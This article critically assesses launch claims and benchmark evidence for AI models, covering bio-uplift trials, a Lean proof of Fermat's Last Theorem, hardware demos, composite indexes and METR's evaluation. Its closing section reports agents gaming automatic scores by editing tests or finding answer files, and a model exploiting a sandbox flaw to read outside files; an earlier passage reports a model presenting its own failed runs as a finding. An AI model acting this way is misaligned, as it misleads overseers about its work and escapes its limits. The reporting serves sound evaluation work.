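Anthropic's expert trials measure how much people can do with the model's help, which a benchmark score doesn't show. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another 16 worked on one about rare earths (a group of metals used in electronics). They had 16 hours to complete the task with Mythos 5.2, and graders then rated their reports. Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card.

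The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The 16-hour time limit is two ordinary working days, so the Mythos estimate implies that the work was about 7.5 times as fast with the model. If the Opus trial had the same limit, the work would be 4.2 times as fast with Opus.

These estimates are opinions about work that nobody did. A direct test would be to give a second group the same task without the model and see how far they got. The estimates also depend on how much work a report contains, not just its quality. If Mythos produced more pages of analysis than Opus, the estimated number of days would rise even if the extra pages were useless.

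The participants' own views are similarly limited by the small size of the groups. Thirteen of the 16 in the bacteriophage group and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished in time without Mythos. Even if they judged this correctly, the 95% range for the bacteriophage figure is wide, from about 57% to 93% of such participants.

No report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which shows the limits of the model's help. The report with the best overall rating came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that specialist knowledge still matters, although one team is weak evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work, and was poor at judging which technical details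 mattered. Such a model could easily help a team produce a long report quickly without making the plan workable.

Some teams had practical problems with Anthropic's products and tools, so the trials may slightly understate what the model can do. Better tools would save time but would not necessarily correct the model's judgment.

### The risk threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and considers the results a modest improvement over earlier models. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have met the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of trial would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

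The complaint is reasonable. The estimated time saved rose 79% from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, and the decision stayed the same. The low feasibility ratings are a good reason for that, but without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a rating of 5 would have changed the outcome. Anthropic might not want to rely on a single number from two small trials that depend on graders' opinions, but it could say in advance which combination of results would change its decision, such as a feasibility rating above a certain level from several teams.

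## Single demonstrations

Anthropic's launch announcement also describes projects that Fable 5.2 completed outside any benchmark, such as a formal proof of a famous theorem, three electronic devices and an operating system. Most of these are single successes. One success shows that the model can do a task, but gives little information about how often it would succeed. If a model succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The average cost per success is therefore uncertain too, because customers also pay for failed attempts.

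Anthropic also chose which projects to publish. A company that tries 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of working, has an 88% chance of at least one success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？*, reports that some people think Anthropic stages these feats to raise its valuation. Demonstrations that outsiders can check deserve more trust than the others, because a faulty proof can't pass a computer check whatever the company's motives.

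### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. If a solution existed, it could be used to define an elliptic curve, a type of curve given by a cubic equation. Ken Ribet had already shown that this curve could not be "modular", meaning it could not correspond to a certain kind of highly symmetric function. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved that every curve of its type is modular, so no solution can exist.

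Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and cite earlier papers, but a Lean proof must include every detail. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains only a small fraction of published mathematics.

Fable 5.2 therefore didn't find a new proof. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, calls the project a show of strength. In *FLT* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads his own project to formalize the theorem, made a similar point about Anthropic's first formalization. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, so he learned almost nothing about the theorem, but he was excited because the same methods could check new research and expose gaps in older papers.

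### The September and November proofs

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, published in September, describes the first attempt. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days. Their early efforts failed because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that divides a theorem into a graph of smaller statements. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise.

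For the new run, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher's directions. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the team received 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Anthropic also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the argument, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) that the first project had proved.

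One agent led the team and 999 helped. Each worked on its own virtual machine without internet access, so none could look up the September proof. They claimed tasks and shared notes in a database, then submitted their proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them. No person steered the work, but the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

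| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Help | Prove2Me and a researcher's directions | Milestones, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

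The new team finished nine times as fast, but it had more than ten times as many agents. Token use is a better measure of efficiency, and it fell by two-thirds. Some of that saving probably came from the milestones and finished lemmas rather than from a better model. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to give Fable 5.1 the same materials and harness.

Two billion output tokens would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price, excluding input, rereading and preparation. Martin writes that Anthropic first tried putting all the agents on one machine, and had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs when the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Buzzard wondered whether the September proof had cost more than the £1 million he has for a five-year project. The proof's output tokens alone would have cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's price.

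### The comparison with Opus 5.5

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same task, also with about 1,000 agents and 30 hours, and plotted both models' progress in a chart. Fable's agents reached the final theorem. Vonk doesn't say how far Opus got, but notes that the caption describes the chart as "a single run per model".

The thousand agents count as one trial, because they shared one lead, one database and one plan. If the lead divides the work badly in the first hour, hundreds of helpers may end up working on duplicate or useless lemmas. Two equally capable models could get very different results for that reason alone. Even five runs of each model would show whether Fable reliably gets further than Opus.

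### What a computer check guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, whether the proof has a hundred lines or 13 million, so a reader doesn't have to trust Anthropic or its model. Someone still has to check that the theorem in the file is the intended one. If a mistake in the statement required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would be trivially true and worthless.

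A program called comparator confirmed that the final statement of the September proof matches Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mistakes in the intermediate definitions matter much less. If the agents had defined "modular" wrongly but still derived the correct final statement, they would still have proved the theorem.

Lean also lets an author leave a step unproved by writing "sorry", or add an assumption as a new axiom. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the September proof contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

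Lean could also have a bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how a security firm made Lean accept a false proof of this theorem. Lean had two ways of evaluating the same piece of text, and they gave different answers, which created a contradiction from which Lean can derive anything. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem in about three hours and the rest in five days. The method needed compiled code, which Lean treats as an extra axiom, so a proof that uses only the three standard axioms can't have used this method.

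Buzzard compiled the September proof himself and ran comparator on it, and it passed. On a machine with 96 processor cores, compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The November proof is one-seventh as long, so it should be faster to check.

### Two problems in black-hole physics

Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Anthropic explained the results a week after the launch in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (Anthropic, 2026). These results are new, unlike the Fermat proof.

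The first concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which a hot gas in a particular kind of curved space gives way to a black hole above a certain temperature. Physicists can study this change through an equivalent quantum theory without gravity, and the calculations are easiest when the particles in that theory interact weakly. Fable completed a calculation for this case. *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed, 2026) dates the calculation to 2003 and describes the transition as abrupt, which would make it similar to water boiling.

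The second problem uses the modular bootstrap, a method for studying certain two-dimensional quantum theories. The possible energies in these theories must satisfy a symmetry called modular invariance, so physicists can rule out combinations of energies without solving each theory in full. The resulting limits can also constrain the lightest black holes in a matching theory of gravity. Fable worked on the "spinless" version, which ignores how the quantum states rotate.

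Mowshowitz links to a paper on each problem and writes that Fable solved one of them "largely anonymously", presumably meaning autonomously. If so, people may have contributed more to the other. Physicists can check both papers by repeating the derivations or testing the formulas on cases with known answers. This requires more expertise than running Lean, but not access to the model. Readers can't tell from the papers how many other problems Anthropic tried.

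### Three electronic devices

Anthropic asked Claude to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), the designs covered component choice, circuit-board layout and firmware, the software built into a device. The circuit-board company Diode Computers then built the prototypes.

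Anthropic's *Testing Claude on real-world electronics design* (2026) reports that all three prototypes worked without fixes to their circuitry. A little over a year earlier, Claude models couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board. A physical prototype is a demanding test because one wrong connection can stop the whole device from working. But the claim is only about circuitry, so it doesn't rule out corrections to the firmware or the case. A working prototype may also be too expensive to manufacture, or fail the radio-interference tests that products must pass before sale.

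Three successes are better evidence than one, but if Anthropic made only three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar devices would be 29% to 100%. EconoTimes reports that Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on BenchCAD 2.1, the closest repeated test, but that benchmark tests 3D modelling rather than circuit design.

Diode is not a neutral judge because it helped Anthropic train earlier models in electronics. Two of its staff describe that work in *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (Asnaghi, Khazan and colleagues). Other engineers could check the devices by building them from the design files.

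In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026), an independent user also tried Fable 5.2 on hardware, asking for a synthesizer module with a display, a filter and parts that a manufacturer could obtain. Fable completed the design, based on a ready-made audio board, after "a bit of back and forth". Customers can probably expect a similar exchange, since a first request rarely settles every choice about size, parts and controls.

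### The operating system and the software migrations

In another demonstration, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, starting from an empty folder. Vonk reports that more than 1,000 subagents (agents that take instructions from another agent) worked on it for eight days straight.

If 1,000 subagents had run the whole time and generated tokens as fast as the Fermat team, they would have produced about 13 billion output tokens, which would cost more than $500,000 at list price. The actual cost could be much lower, because a project like this may need all its subagents only at certain times. Even so, few customers could afford to repeat the project several times to find out how often it works.

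Fable started with an empty folder, so it had no existing code to build on, but it had probably seen the code of other operating systems in training. The difficulty of the task also depends on what the finished system can do. A system that starts up and displays a command line is a common student project, while one that runs a modern web browser on many kinds of computer takes far more work.

No single test can certify an operating system the way Lean certifies a proof. Outsiders with the source code could install the system, run ordinary programs and look for crashes and security flaws. Vonk warns that a thousand agents also produce a thousand times as much work to check, and that whoever gave the instruction remains responsible for mistakes. FrontierSWE v2 gives better evidence of how reliably Fable handles long software projects, because it has 34 tasks and five attempts at each.

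Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". A migration moves a program to a new language, database or platform while keeping its behavior the same. Because engineers were involved, these projects are evidence of what people can do with Fable rather than what it can do alone. The company itself judged that they were infeasible without the model. A team may call a migration infeasible because it would take two years and nobody would pay for it. In that case, the model saved valuable time on work that engineers could have done without it.

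Outsiders can't check any of this without access to Anthropic's internal code and records. A more informative account would compare the original and migrated programs on the same tests and give the hours engineers spent on corrections.

### The robot video

Anthropic's video shows Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots as they solve a puzzle cube, take the cap off a bottle and sketch a robot. The video adds evidence beyond the simulated RoboDojo score because these tasks involve some difficulties that simulators reproduce poorly. To unscrew a cap, for example, the robot has to grip it firmly enough to turn it without crushing the bottle, then let go and repeat the movement.

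A video can't show how many attempts came before the successful one. Viewers also can't easily tell how much of the work the model did, since ordinary software can calculate the moves that solve a puzzle cube. Fable might have planned every turn, or only decided when to start each routine. For others to check the result, Anthropic would need to release the harness and report the number of attempts, the time per task and any human intervention.

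### Testimonials from Vercel and Datadog

Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 helped finish projects in a few days that his team had spent weeks on with other models. Matt Lee of Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, compared Fable to an incident commander that sends faster models to gather information while it coordinates the work. Franzen reports both accounts and notes that Anthropic selected them for the launch. Mowshowitz believes the testimonials are AI-written.

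Haddad's comparison probably favors Fable, because Fable joined the projects after other models had worked on them for weeks. Those models may have written useful code or ruled out approaches that didn't work. Lee describes a way of working rather than a measured improvement, though this approach could save money if cheaper models do most of the reading.

Franzen suggests that engineering teams measure for themselves how long a change takes to pass review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. A team could randomly assign its next 40 projects to Fable or Opus 5.5 and record both measures, along with the cost. The result would apply mainly to that team's work, but it would include the failures that a launch testimonial leaves out.

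## Composite scores and tests by outside organisations

Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests into one number. Its results against GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that is not in Anthropic's launch table, are mixed. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's index, Fable does much better when Epoch's staff grade real work by hand, and Astra does better on a set of specialist tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. METR, which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, doubts that the model can fully automate AI research.

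### How a composite index works

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. Its maker chooses several benchmarks and decides how much each should count:

index = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The weights, which add up to 1, can decide the ranking. Suppose one model scores 80% on coding and 60% on science, while another scores 70% and 72%. With equal weights, the second model leads 71 to 70. If coding counts for 60% of the index, the first leads 72 to 70.8.

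An average also requires every model to take every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by using a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The example below uses invented benchmarks, an s of 0.1, and two models with capabilities of 160 and 166.

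| Difficulty of the benchmark | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| 150 | 73% | 83% | 10 |
| 170 | 27% | 40% | 13 |

The two models score almost the same on the easiest benchmark, although the gap in ability between them is as large as on the hardest. The method doesn't count a dash in a results table for or against a model. But it assumes that a single underlying ability explains most scores, so it describes a model with uneven skills poorly. The units also have no natural meaning, so a rise from 160 to 166 may not matter as much in practice as a rise from 120 to 126.

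### Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index

Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, and Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in October, scores 59. Fable's lead in the launch table is about the same size, averaging 4.9 points across FrontierSWE, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science, Chartography, AutomationBench and the AA-Briefcase rubric. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated Fable's overall lead over Carbon, but the two comparisons may share some tests and so may not be fully independent.

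Fable's score comes from its max effort setting and includes fallback answers from older models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It generated 275 million tokens across the nine sets of tests, almost four times as many as the median model. At Fable's list price, its output would cost $11,000 and the median model's about $2,800.

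A user also waits more than four minutes for a reply to begin. O’Shei concludes that the model suits overnight work, such as checking software or searching legal documents, better than interactive work. This is fair for max effort, but lower settings could be much faster. On FrontierCode, Fable did about as well at high effort as at max, for less than a sixth of the cost. O’Shei doesn't give times for rival models, and 45 minutes may be normal for tasks of this length.

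Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. If Fable spent the whole 45 minutes generating tokens, fast mode could reduce the time to 18 minutes and raise the cost to about $53. It would not shorten any time the agent spent waiting for a program to run.

### Building 3D scenes

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-3D, in which models build interactive 3D scenes for a web browser. It has 55 tasks, and the models work without internet access. Reviewers see two models' scenes for the same task and choose the better one without knowing which model made it. EconoTimes gives the Elo scores on November 10:

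| Model | Elo score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 1271 | 1246 to 1297 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1204 | 1176 to 1232 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1202 | 1174 to 1231 |

Fable's interval lies entirely above the other two, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the Elo formula, Fable should win about 60% of its comparisons with either model. Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, is level with Opus 5.5.

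The result also helps explain why Fable is far ahead of Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) but slightly behind it in the AA-Briefcase comparisons of office work. AA-3D and AA-Briefcase both rank models by head-to-head comparisons, but Fable clearly wins only on 3D scenes. The difference therefore probably depends more on the type of work than on the ranking method.

### Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's version of it

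Epoch calculates separate indexes for some subjects, which can rank models differently from the main one. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores from before the 5.2 release:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ECI | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. Even a subject index doesn't predict results on every benchmark in that subject. For example, Fable 5.1 led Astra on Epoch's software index but scored more than 8 points lower on FrontierSWE.

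Scores can also change without any change in the model, because new results alter Epoch's estimates. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164. That tied it with Gemini 4 Argon, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A two-point difference between scores published on different dates is therefore not good evidence that one model is better.

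According to Hong, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now roughly tied for the highest score. Fable was previously behind Opus 5.5, and its rise is consistent with the launch table, where Fable 5.2 beats both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks.

Anthropic calculates its own version of this index, called AECI, for its system cards. The card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes AECI as an internal fork of ECI, distinct from Epoch's public leaderboard. AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, since the two can use different benchmarks.

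Anthropic uses AECI mainly to track how quickly its models improve. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Opus 4.7 scored one point above that line, within the margin of error. At the same rate, a model released ten weeks after its predecessor would gain about 2.6 points. A much larger rise would suggest that progress had sped up, or that the new model was unusually large.

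A third possibility is that Anthropic's training improves results on its internal benchmarks more than on other work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this concern about Mythos Preview, whose score was far above the earlier trend. Epoch's index, ECI, helps check this because Anthropic doesn't choose its tests. If a model rises much more on AECI than on ECI, the choice of tests may explain some of the difference.

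### How GPT-6.2 Astra changes the ranking

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's launch table includes only GPT-6 Astra, so the 13 leads in 15 score lines don't include a comparison with OpenAI's newer model.

Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). If Carbon still scores 59, Astra must score between 59 and Fable's 65.

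Astra leads on GDPx, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched on November 1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 206 tasks, which come from 14 data companies and cover eleven fields where the authors expect powerful models to matter most, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. The last column below assumes that every task counts equally.

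| Model | GDPx score | Equivalent number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | 40 |
| Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 34 |
| Opus 5.5, on launch day | 12% | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% | 21 |

Astra's 2.9-point lead is equivalent to six tasks. If each task is a single pass or fail and the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Fable, Opus and Carbon rank in the same order as in the launch table's FrontierCode row.

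Safety filters lower the scores of both Fable and Astra on GDPx. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking, which leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI still leads in this ranking. The second ranking better reflects what the models can do, though the first is closer to what a customer gets.

SemiAnalysis also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was poor at software engineering, so its overall lead must come from other fields. A software company therefore has less reason to choose it over Fable than the overall score suggests. However, Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models almost always gave the best performance for the money across GDPx as a whole.

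### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch also tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, from October. A rubric score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

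Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

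In the November round, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If Epoch used the same tasks and rubric in both rounds, Fable gained 17 points in a month and OpenAI's model gained nothing. If the November round had 11 tasks, as the October round did, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, Fable's 17-point lead would be 2.8 standard errors.

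The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Most benchmarks set a clear task with a definite way to succeed, whereas Epoch's staff also reward judgment. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results.

A model can have a high average score even when no task is ready to hand over. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. To do so two times in three, it would need a 98% chance on each.

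Fable 5.2 did better on RLI, where human reviewers accepted 41.3% of its freelance projects. If it had the same chance of success on each of 11 Epoch tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Epoch's standard may be higher, or its tasks may depend more on knowing what colleagues want.

The difference also comes partly from how Epoch chose its tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The models may therefore still be able to do some of Epoch's work, even though they failed every remaining task. Two Claude models also met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor, but not of an employee, when they analysed a data center.

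Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that checks its own draft may therefore approve something a colleague would send back.

### METR's evaluation before release

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API. The organisation's conclusions date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR believes the model is "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked objectively.

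The main test behind this conclusion was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model being tested has to find changes to the training program that save time without making the trained model worse. METR can measure both the time and the quality, so it doesn't need to judge whether the idea behind a change was good.

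METR also relied on a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of its researchers. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran the same speedrun, along with an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR (2026) also had ten business days and used five tasks.

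METR's finding agrees with the launch table, in which Fable 5.2 scores 22 points higher than Fable 5.1 in scientific computing and 13 points higher in long software projects. But some of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, so its finding is weaker support than a fully independent test would provide. The comparison is with Fable 5.1, so it doesn't help customers choose between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

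METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. The model could still speed up that work a great deal. For example, if AI did 60% of a research project ten times as fast and people did the other 40% at their usual speed, the project would finish about 2.2 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this distinction with much more internal evidence. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

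METR wrote the two reports under different terms. Anthropic did not pay for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. For the later assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

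### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the model. If the model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can conclude only that its horizon is longer than those tasks.

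The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes this problem with Mythos Preview in March. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new set of tasks includes some that take people far longer. Longer tasks take more work to prepare because people have to complete them first. If time horizons doubled every four months, as in METR's earlier plot, a 16-hour horizon would reach 128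 hours in a year. Having two people each complete 20 tasks of that length would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, where more hours of human testing don't solve the problem. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. The models also scored philosophical arguments, but did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if an evaluation can pass METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use.

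Critics doubt that time horizons on benchmark tasks apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours would reliably handle only one-hour tasks in practice.

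Some of that gap may come from vague instructions or missing background information rather than a lack of technical skill. Employees have to deal with these problems, which benchmark designers try to remove. The comparison doesn't include Fable 5.2, but it is still a reason not to treat success on a 20-hour FrontierSWE project as proof that Fable can do 20 hours of any engineer's work.

### Cheating and automatic scores

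Automatic scoring can also reward a model for work it hasn't done. For example, an agent might change a test so that its faulty program passes, or find a file that contains the answers.

As an extreme example with invented rates, suppose one model cheats in 5% of its attempts on a benchmark and a rival cheats in 2%, and every cheating attempt earns full marks instead of zero. The first model's score would be 5 points too high and the rival's 2 points too high, so any lead the first model had would be overstated by 3 points. An error of that size could account for most of a lead like Fable's 4.4 points over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE, but very little of its 35-point lead on RoboDojo.

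The true effect is probably smaller on most benchmarks. Some attempts that involve cheating would have passed without it, and benchmark makers often check for cheating, as Cognition did in FrontierCode 1.1.

But cheating may not be evenly spread across tasks. A model that always cheated on a kind of task that made up 5% of the total, and never on the others, would also have a cheating rate of 5%. Scores on most benchmarks would then be unaffected, but the score on a benchmark made up of those tasks could be badly wrong.

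Anthropic also reported, in its card for the earlier 5.1 pair, that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but on a benchmark such files could include the hidden tests.

Anyone relying on an automatic score therefore needs to know whether the testers read some of the successful attempts, especially when the leading models are only a few points apart. Cheating is less likely to explain hand-graded results, such as Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch's test.
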